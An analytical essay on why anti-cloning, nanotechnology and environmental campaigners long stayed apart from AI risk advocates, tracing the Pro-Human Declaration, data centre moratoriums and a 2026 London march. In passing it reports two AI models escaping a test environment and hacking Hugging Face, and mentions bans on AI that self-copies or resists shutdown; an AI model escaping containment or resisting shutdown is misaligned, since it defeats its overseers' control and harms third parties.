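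The Pro-Human Declaration, which the same institute helped to launch in March 2026, is more revealing because it sounds much like the older literature against enhancement. *“This is What it Means to be Pro-Human” Declares Broad Coalition* (Hardin, 2026) lists faith groups, conservative media figures, labour unions and progressive organisations among its backers. The preamble condemns "an influential fringe" that wants to alter or replace humanity, and speaks of dignity, family, faith and flourishing. The 33 principles forbid AI systems that can copy themselves or resist shutdown. Self-copying was Joy's main fear about robots, though the text does not mention him. A signer may care mostly about chatbots and children, so signing does not prove that someone expects a catastrophe.

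The signatories include Ryan T. Anderson, president of the Ethics and Public Policy Center, a conservative research institute that published The New Atlantis in the journal's early years. Joe Allen, who has written a book against transhumanism, signed for a group called Humans First. David Wood of the London Futurists, a long-standing transhumanist, also signed.

Two organisations connect the declaration directly to the data centre campaign. Progressive Democrats of America signed both the letter of December 2025 and the declaration. The North Carolina Environmental Justice Network endorsed the declaration, and its co-director, Rania Masri, also spoke for it in the announcement of the data centre coalition. Neither group took part in the earlier campaigns over cloning and nanotechnology. The people and groups who did are divided as follows:

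| Person or group | Earlier role | Position on AI |
|---|---|---|
| McKibben | Wrote *Enough* | Backed the 2023 pause and signed the extinction statement; not on the 2026 declaration |
| The New Atlantis | Published critics of enhancement | Signed the 2026 declaration |
| Jaron Lanier | Greenpeace's 2003 report relied on his doubts about software | Signed the 2026 declaration |
| Foresight Institute | Promoted nanotechnology and replied to the ETC Group | Beatrice Ekers, who works there, signed the 2026 declaration |
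| Greenpeace and Friends of the Earth | Opposed cloning; sought limits on nanomaterials | Signed both data centre letters; not on the declaration |
| Science and Environmental Health Network | Convened the Wingspread meeting | Signed the first data centre letter; not on the declaration |
| ETC Group and Center for Genetics and Society | Led campaigns on nanotechnology and heritable editing | Not on the first data centre letter or the declaration |
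| Kass, Fukuyama and Sandel | Argued for limits on enhancement | Not on the declaration |

Food & Water Watch did not sign the declaration either, even though it supports a stricter ban. A missing signature is weak evidence about anyone's views, since they may never have seen the text or may dislike one of its 33 principles. But the absence of the best-known environmental organisations is notable, because the declaration was open to groups from any country, hundreds signed it, and these organisations were campaigning against the AI industry at the time.

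The Future of Life Institute had tried to link climate and AI before. In February 2024, it and The Elders, a group of former political leaders founded by Nelson Mandela, published a letter asking governments to act on the climate crisis, pandemics, nuclear weapons and ungoverned AI together. The letter drew 2,672 signatures, a small fraction of the number the statement on superintelligence later drew.

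In November 2026 the institute promoted a narrower statement, which accuses Anthropic of a reckless race towards AI that can build its own successors. *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (Future of Life Institute, 2026) names nobody from the earlier campaigns among the signers, but it does name the psychologist Steven Pinker. Pinker had attacked the President's Council on Bioethics in his 2008 essay *The Stupidity of Dignity*. In 2015, when campaigners wanted to ban heritable gene editing, he told bioethicists to get out of the way of research.

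## Why the restraint coalition and AI risk advocacy stayed apart

Restraint campaigners called for moratoriums two decades before AI risk advocates did, but hardly any of the campaigners wanted one on AI until 2023. The table compares the seven cases on six questions.

| Case | What should stop | For how long | Main grounds | Debt to Joy | On AI | What came of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| McKibben's *Enough*, 2003 | Heritable changes, cloned children, assemblers | No expiry, though voters could lift it | Meaning, consent, competition among parents | Large | About ten pages; feared machines would replace people | Many reviews, no law traceable to it |
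| Philosophers and lawyers, from 1997 | From cloning alone to most enhancement | Mostly permanent | Dignity, equality, giftedness, the unity of the species | Little; Fukuyama disagreed with him | Only Fukuyama, on whether machines can feel | A draft treaty no government adopted |
| Cloning alliance, 2001–2005 | Cloned children and research on cloned embryos | Permanent ban, or a moratorium on research | Embryos, women's health, commercial eugenics | None visible | Nothing | No federal ban; a nonbinding UN declaration |
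| ETC Group, from 2002 | New nanomaterials, molecular manufacturing | Until a public evaluation | Toxicity, corporate power | His grouping of technologies | A tool of surveillance and control | No moratorium; European labelling and data rules |
| Greenpeace, 2003 | Release of nanoparticles | Until clear evidence of safety | Precaution | None acknowledged | Dismissed takeover; worried about spying and weapons | Official advice similar to its demand |
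| Heritable editing, 2015–2026 | Pregnancies with edited embryos | Permanent, or five to ten years | Safety, inequality | None acknowledged | Nothing notable | Most leading countries prevent it |
| AI, 2023–2026 | Data centres; for some, superintelligence | Until laws or standards exist; permanent for superintelligence | Energy, water, bills, jobs; later extinction | None acknowledged | The subject itself | Many local halts, no federal law |

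Joy had linked genetics, nanotechnology and robotics with one argument about self-replication. Apart from McKibben, later campaigners each took up only one or two of the three, and usually left out robotics. At least five overlapping reasons may explain this. The years from 2014 to 2022 are hard to judge because the restraint coalition and AI risk advocates wrote little about each other.

### The distance of strong AI

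Environmentalists may have thought that strong AI was too far off to worry about. If so, they would probably have said so, shown as little interest in other distant technologies, and become more concerned as AI improved.

The evidence from 2000 to 2014 is mixed on whether the two groups stayed apart because AI seemed remote. Greenpeace's 2003 report forecast that its readers would not live to see strong AI. But the ETC Group wanted to stop laboratories from trying to build molecular assemblers, even though nobody knew how to build those either.

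AI risk advocates were themselves unsure when human-level AI would arrive. In *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues (2010) admitted that they could not say with much confidence that it would arrive in the next few decades, but they wanted to prepare because nobody could rule it out and the stakes were so high. An environmentalist could have reached the same conclusion from the precautionary principle. The two sides therefore disagreed less about the forecast than about how to act under uncertainty.

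The explanation fits what little is known about the middle period, since McKibben said in 2019 that AI felt peripheral because it was not as far along as climate change. It fits the years since 2023 even better. McKibben backed a pause within months of ChatGPT's release. Klare (2026) recounts in *How AI Could Kill Us All* that in July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped from a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, an online library of AI models. On 8 September the engineer Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning that the people building AI thought it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. By the end of September, Food & Water Watch was asking its supporters to back a ban on superintelligence.

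Distance accounts for the timing better than the other four explanations, but it doesn't explain why Greenpeace's October 2026 petition still left out loss of control.

### The transhumanist founders

The people who first organised against AI risk were mostly transhumanists, and critics of enhancement saw transhumanism as the enemy. If this kept the two groups apart, we would expect each to have treated the other as an opponent, and relations to have improved as AI risk advocacy attracted people with no interest in enhancement. We would also expect environmental groups to have minded the link to transhumanism less than Kass or Fukuyama did.

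A month after Joy's essay, the Extropy Institute's website published *Embrace, Don’t Relinquish, the Future* (2000), which called his thoughts on relinquishment unrealistic and accused him of ignoring earlier work on future technologies. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute began that year under the name Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. Its original purpose was to "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence", according to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. Most of its donors were transhumanists and futurists. Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of AI safety* describes 2000 to 2012 as a period of close connections with transhumanism.

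The two groups had conflicting ideas as well as different members. In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom (2002) defined an existential risk as one that would either annihilate intelligent life originating on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". That potential included becoming posthuman, meaning much more intelligent and long-lived than people are now, so a civilisation that survived but never became posthuman would also have suffered an existential disaster. One possible cause Bostrom listed was a "fundamentalist religious or ecological movement" that came to dominate the world and permanently stopped progress.

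By this definition, stopping at present human limits forever, as *Enough* seemed to recommend, would belong in the same category as human extinction. McKibben's position might not have met the definition, because he was willing to let later generations vote for engineered children. Bostrom also thought such outcomes much less likely than sudden extinction. Still, it is hard to imagine McKibben joining a campaign against existential risk defined this way.

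Not all transhumanists rejected Joy. In April 2001 Eugene Leitl, who belonged to the same mailing list as Yudkowsky, wrote that Joy was "right on the money" about AI and that researchers should hold off until they were ready. Bostrom thanked Joy for discussions of his paper. Among advocates of restraint, Fukuyama called transhumanism the world's most dangerous idea in 2004, but the ETC Group was less hostile. It included the Foresight Institute in its list of nanotechnology watchdogs. Bostrom had presented an early version of his paper at the institute's 2001 gathering.

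Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* brought the subject to many readers who did not want to become posthuman, but the older outlook remained influential. *Democratising Risk*, a critique by researchers within the field that first circulated in 2021, argues that what it calls the techno-utopian approach does not represent the values of most people. It proposes studying extinction risk separately from any view of what a good future would contain. This would have removed the obstacle in Bostrom's definition, since a person can oppose both extinction and designer babies.

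By 2026 a long-standing transhumanist and someone who had written a book against transhumanism could sign the same declaration on AI. Some of the old difference in temperament survives in attitudes to economic growth. In AI Impacts' *The Broader Fossil Fuel Community*, a researcher on AI risk doubted that most environmentalists who want less economic activity recognise how much suffering this would cause. The transhumanist background of AI risk advocacy therefore explains much of its separation from critics of enhancement before 2014, but much less of its separation from Greenpeace or from anyone today.

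### Different fears

Environmentalists feared harm to nature, critics of enhancement feared harm to equality or meaning, and AI risk advocates feared that people would lose control of their machines. If this difference was the main reason they stayed apart, we would expect each side to have ranked the other's danger low, and their demands to have been easy to satisfy separately.

Bostrom's 2002 paper ranks the ways humanity might suddenly die out, roughly in order of probability. Badly programmed superintelligence comes fourth. Runaway global warming comes last, and Bostrom hoped technology could counteract it. He left out biodiversity loss and the build-up of air pollution because he thought them too unlikely to cause a global terminal disaster. He did not think smaller disasters acceptable, but an environmentalist who read the paper would have found the movement's main concerns at the bottom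 of the list or missing from it.

The two groups' fears partly overlapped. Yudkowsky and colleagues warned that superintelligent machines might harvest all the available solar, chemical and nuclear energy for their own purposes. They presented this as a threat to human survival, but it would also be an environmental disaster that destroyed forests and oceans. The two sides could in principle have formed an alliance on these grounds, and grey goo was already a danger that could concern both.

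The best evidence for 2014 to 2022 is again McKibben, who worried in 2019 that AI would undermine human meaning even if it worked as intended. The difference has been easier to see since 2023 because both sides have campaigned against the same companies. In *Within Bounds*, Green Screen Coalition's statement for an international AI summit, more than 100 organisations asked for AI systems to be compatible with planetary boundaries, the limits on the pressure people can safely put on the Earth. In Truthdig's *Trying to End the Power Suck*, Wenonah Hauter of Food & Water Watch calls data centres "an existential threat for communities". She was referring to electricity bills and environmental damage, whereas Bostrom had used "existential" to refer to the end of humanity.

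The left had its own version. Krystal Two Bulls, an organiser with the Indigenous environmental group Honor the Earth, described the fight as a "techno-feudal battle" in In These Times' *Everybody Hates Data Centers*. Fear of rule by billionaires is closer than worry about water to the fear of losing control of AI, but the feared rulers are human. Breaking up the technology companies would not necessarily prevent people from losing control of an AI.

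This difference explains why environmental groups targeted data centres, but not why they said so little about AI before 2023, when they could already have objected to it on their own grounds.

### Moratoriums or research

Restraint campaigners wanted to stop dangerous work, whereas early AI risk advocates wanted to do it themselves, safely. This difference seems to have divided them. Early AI risk advocates argued against halts in their writing, and contact between the two groups increased once AI risk advocates started asking for halts.

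In a section on relinquishment, Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001) responds to Joy by name. It distinguishes cloning and modified food from what Yudkowsky called catalytic technologies, such as AI and nanotechnology. Opponents of cloning succeed if it stays rare, which he thought at least vaguely plausible. But because a single success in building AI may be enough to change everything, its opponents have to prevent anyone from ever building it.

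Yudkowsky did not believe that anyone could do this. Joy repeatedly wrote that "we" must give up these technologies, and Yudkowsky answered that humanity lacked the unity the word implied. A ban might hold in most countries, but computers would keep getting cheaper, so AI would become available to disobedient governments, then to smaller factions, and eventually to "a lone hacker in a basement". He suggested that anyone hoping to turn the whole planet away from computing should practise first by getting rid of nuclear weapons.

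Yudkowsky disliked regulation almost as much. He expected Congress to prefer rules that sounded absolute, like Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, and he expected those rules to fail. He also thought an antitechnology campaign would encourage people to imagine AI as a resentful creature that needed restraining, which he considered a dangerous misunderstanding. He thought it "spectacularly unlikely" that any campaign group would ever be careful enough to avoid this mistake.

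Leitl's message prompted Yudkowsky to put his case in numbers. Suppose that developing AI carefully carries a 20 percent risk of disaster. Relinquishment has a 1 percent chance of eliminating the risk, but a 99 percent chance of failing and leaving the work to people who hide it, with a 60 percent risk. The total risk under relinquishment is 0.99 × 60, or about 59 percent, which is nearly three times the risk of careful development.

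The arithmetic is right, but the conclusion depends on the 1 percent. If relinquishment works with probability *q*, the risk is 60 × (1 − *q*) percent, which falls below 20 percent once *q* is above two-thirds. The example also leaves out Leitl's actual request, a delay, which could reduce the risk from careful development without abolishing AI. Yudkowsky replied that slowing down would increase the risk, and asked for an argument to the contrary as detailed as his own.

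Bostrom reached a similar position by different reasoning. He thought that a feasible technology with large commercial potential probably could not be prevented. He therefore proposed differential technological development, which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up the ones that protect against them. He included superintelligence among the technologies to speed up. He argued that people would have to face its dangers sooner or later, and that a well-made superintelligence could help them survive nanotechnology. The Wingspread statement had assigned the burden of proof, and Bostrom wrote in a footnote that any version of the precautionary principle that does so can easily become unreasonably simplistic.

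Bostrom accepted that some halts could be justified. He argued that if assemblers arrived before defences against them, countries would need to restrict them temporarily, by force if other countries refused to cooperate. The ETC Group also wanted restrictions on molecular manufacturing, though it is unlikely to have supported a pre-emptive strike.

Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, complained in *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI* (2003) that the Singularity Institute had failed to recognise the importance of the political process in making AI safe. The institute did not change its position, and in 2010 Yudkowsky and colleagues again cited Joy and replied that AI's benefits and competitive advantages would make a restrictive treaty difficult to enforce.

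AI risk advocates still mainly asked for research in the next period. The Future of Life Institute's first open letter on AI, in January 2015, called for work on making AI robust and beneficial, without proposing a halt. McKibben immediately supported the institute's 2023 letter, which did propose one. By then Yudkowsky also wanted AI development to stop. In 2025 he published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Nate Soares, the president of the institute that had originally planned to build superhuman AI.

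Early on, Yudkowsky and Joy both expected dangerous AI to need little more than knowledge and cheap computers, but so far they have been wrong. According to Andy Masley, a blogger who writes about data centres, companies now train the most advanced models at perhaps a dozen enormous sites. In this respect AI has come to resemble nuclear weapons, which Joy had contrasted it with. A halt therefore looks more enforceable now than it did in 2001, though cheaper methods could change that.

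It is hard to tell how much the change of demand mattered, because AI improved dramatically at the same time. Nicholas Albery's 1999 petition was a political demand for control of AI, and Greenpeace's 2003 report set it aside. This is only partial evidence, but it suggests that if the Singularity Institute had called for a halt in 2003, it would not have won over many environmentalists, though it might have interested McKibben.

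### Money, allies and the charge of hype

Two movements can agree on a good deal and still stay apart because they have different funders and allies. If this was an important reason here, we would expect AI risk advocates to have raised money from sources that made environmentalists uncomfortable, the two sides to have supported different politicians, and people on the left to have dismissed extinction warnings because of who was making them.

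The institutions were separate from the start. Environmental groups had members and foundations, while the Singularity Institute relied on people who cared about the technological future. In a conversation published by the charity evaluator GiveWell (2011), the Skype co-developer Jaan Tallinn said that the institute's most important contribution was pointing out the problem of Friendly AI. Tallinn became a major donor to the field. But nobody could plausibly have called the warnings industry publicity in those years, because the institute was tiny and no large company was selling AI by saying that it might kill people.

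The suspicion became more reasonable after 2014. OpenAI's founders cited safety as a reason for starting the company in 2015, and wealthy people in technology paid for much of the research on AI risk. *Democratising Risk* argues that the field's dominant approach was aligned with the interests of elites who were adding to the danger.

In 2023 the heads of three leading AI laboratories signed the statement on extinction, and many critics concluded that the warnings were advertising. Philip Ball's *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, published in Prospect in October 2026, makes the fullest recent case for this view. Ball argues that the industry has set the terms of the debate by cultivating a myth of brilliant men whose inventions no one else can understand. He adds that the industry treats technical progress as a law of nature, so people argue about the probability of doom and forget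 to ask who is making the decisions.

Yudkowsky and Bostrom were writing about the danger of AI more than a decade before OpenAI existed. Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak more freely about it, and Coxon gave up a job at Anthropic. If the warnings were mainly publicity, we would expect them to have started with the companies and come mostly from people who profit from them. A company can still benefit from a true warning, since a product that might end the world sounds powerful, and executives who say they fear AI while building it invite suspicion. But the motives of companies and executives are not evidence about whether the machines are dangerous.

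Ball's point about inevitability is better. In 2001 and 2002, Yudkowsky and Bostrom treated advanced AI as practically unstoppable, which gave people a reason to build it. It is a much weaker criticism of Yudkowsky today, since he now wants a ban. He would presumably agree with the slogan that University of Michigan graduate employees use in their campaign, "AI is not inevitable".

Some critics support intervention without accepting the warnings. The computer scientist Cal Newport, in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, argues that language model companies cannot build superintelligence but behave recklessly because they believe they can. He gives the attack on Hugging Face as an example. Newport's confidence about what the models will never do resembles Arnall's in 2003, which events overturned. But his argument about recklessness doesn't depend on that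 confidence, and someone who accepted only that argument could still vote for a halt.

The political division showed in congressional races. Understanding AI's *Bernie Sanders has a plan to stop the AI industry* describes a March 2026 primary in North Carolina in which Sanders endorsed Nida Allam against Representative Valerie Foushee. A political fund led by the AI safety advocate Brad Carson backed Foushee, who narrowly won. In San Francisco, Scott Wiener, who wrote California's vetoed AI safety bill, ran for Congress against a former chief of staff to Ocasio-Cortez. Brian Merchant, a journalist who covers AI and labour, told Understanding AI that Sanders's comments about existential risk had alienated some people on the labour left.

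By September 2026 the left was openly divided on AI risk. Klare's article in The Nation, which had published Rifkin's petition against cloning, took the risk of extinction seriously. The left-leaning outlet Zeteo commissioned *How to Stop AI From Killing Humanity* (Soares, 2026) and an opposing, sceptical essay by the technology critic Paris Marx. President Trump called talk of AI's dangers a hoax spread by the people who warn about climate change. Most climate and AI risk advocates had never worked together, but Trump's opposition to both groups may give them a reason to.

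### The argument over data centres

AI risk advocates disagree about whether to join the campaign against data centres. The campaign has the popular support they lack. Spotlight PA (2026) reports a Gallup poll in which 70 percent of Americans opposed local construction of AI data centres, including 75 percent of Democrats and 63 percent of Republicans. By contrast, about 200 people came to the largest American protest about AI safety up to March 2026.

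Masley shares the fear of advanced AI but makes the most detailed case against an alliance. He is an effective altruist, one of a group of people who try to work out how to do the most good and who provide much of AI risk advocacy's support. He has spent a year and a half correcting what he considers false claims about data centres, especially about water. His objections are partly practical:

- Companies that one county turns away usually find another. Masley cites an estimate by the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan that a state ban lasting a year would delay AI by 5 to 10 hours, even if nobody built the blocked centres elsewhere.
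- New restrictions mostly limit how many people can use AI, while training continues at the big sites. The public would then see less of what the models can do as they became more dangerous.
- Voters may treat a moratorium as the toughest position on AI, and give politicians credit for it that they should have to earn by regulating the models.

Multiplying Narayanan's estimate by fifty gives only about 10 days to three weeks for a national ban over a year, but this probably understates the effect, because companies could no longer make up for the shortage elsewhere. Masley thinks a national moratorium might be good policy if strict export controls kept China from catching up. He gives too little weight to revenue. Companies pay for training partly with what customers spend, so restricting use would eventually restrict training too.

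Masley cares more about honesty than about any of these calculations. He argues that AI risk advocates are asking people to believe something extraordinary, so they must not be caught repeating false statistics about water. This is a good reason to avoid those statistics but a weaker reason to stay out of the campaign, since electricity bills and local air pollution are real issues, and an ally can sign a demand without endorsing every claim the campaign makes.

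Other AI risk advocates fear that if Republicans come to regard AI safety as left-wing environmentalism, a treaty on superintelligence may become harder to get. Supporters of cooperation answer that local campaigners have found a place where ordinary people can exert power, and that AI risk advocates mostly have not, after years of trying to persuade experts and executives. Carson, whose fund had opposed Sanders's candidate, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that if the White House's limited approach to regulation failed, "plan B is Bernie at the moment."

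Senator Bernie Sanders was trying to combine the two causes. The findings in the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) open with experts' warnings of catastrophe from unchecked AI. The announcement from his office, *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, presents the bill as a pause in AI development "to ensure the safety of humanity". The idea of a moratorium on data centers came from the environmental campaign, and much of the justification came from AI risk advocacy.

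Opponents of data centres themselves doubt how far their campaign can go. Schneier on Security's *The Fight Against AI Data Centers Is Important* (2026) calls it only a starting point. Campaigners tend to defeat speculative, early-stage projects, while companies with enough money can push through more advanced ones. Saline township in Michigan, which has 3,000 people, rejected a centre backed by OpenAI and Oracle, but the developers sued and won a settlement that let them build it. Campaigners therefore have reason to seek allies whose demands go beyond planning permission, though many people at township meetings only want the centre built somewhere else.

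### One march in London

The two sides tried working together on 28 February 2026, when PauseAI, a group founded in 2023 to seek a halt to advanced AI, held a march in London with a new group called Pull the Plug. Frieda Lurken co-founded both Pull the Plug and the climate movement Extinction Rebellion. Lurken said in Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’* that people did not have to choose between present harms and less likely but very serious ones in the future.

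The organisers and their allies described the march differently. PauseAI (2026) counted more than 300 marchers, who demanded that chief executives publicly support a pause. Global Action Plan (2026), an environmental charity, included the march in its days of action against data centres and emphasised a call for citizens' assemblies on AI. Extinction Rebellion UK's *March Against the Machines* (2026), written by a volunteer, put the crowd in the thousands and linked the march's message to the group's three demands. The volunteer's example of a loss of control was systems appearing in schools and workplaces before anyone had asked for them.

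Phil Hazelden, a programmer who fears extinction, came away disappointed. Understanding AI reports that he wrote on his blog that most of the speeches were "frankly dumb" and that he did not want to lend weight to a generic protest against big technology companies. He was still willing to ally with people he disagreed with, but did not feel the other group was cooperating with him. Members of the alliance against cloning also had different reasons for joining, but they at least agreed on which bill to oppose.

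### Whether there was a coalition to connect

The five explanations all assume two movements that could have allied. But the critics of enhancement and the environmental groups had little to do with each other after their split over embryos, and some of the most prominent critics, such as Kass and Sandel, were scholars without an organisation. AI risk advocacy was hardly a movement either. As late as 2010, Yudkowsky and colleagues wrote that their institute was too small to do the research they thought necessary. The two sides may have stayed apart simply because a few dozen people on one had no contact with a few hundred on the other.

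The lack of a coalition is a good explanation for Kass and Fukuyama, who largely stayed with biology, but a poor one for the environmental groups. Friends of the Earth, the ETC Group and Kimbrell's centre worked together on nanomaterials in 2007 and on synthetic biology in 2012, so they had a network that could take up an unfamiliar technology, but for two decades they did not use it for AI.

The two sides have now connected. McKibben signed the extinction statement in 2023, Food & Water Watch adopted the extinction argument in 2026, and Lurken helped to organise a joint march. Before 2023 their organisations had almost no connection, though Joy provided a thin link. McKibben built a book on Joy's essay, and Bostrom discussed his own paper with Joy before publishing it.

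The newer connections mostly involve people and groups that were not part of the earlier campaigns. Extinction Rebellion began in 2018, and Sanders did not lead the fight against cloning or nanotechnology. McKibben is the main exception. Food & Water Watch's *The New Coalition Taking on Big Tech's AI Data Centers* lists Third Act, which he founded, on the coalition's coordinating committee.
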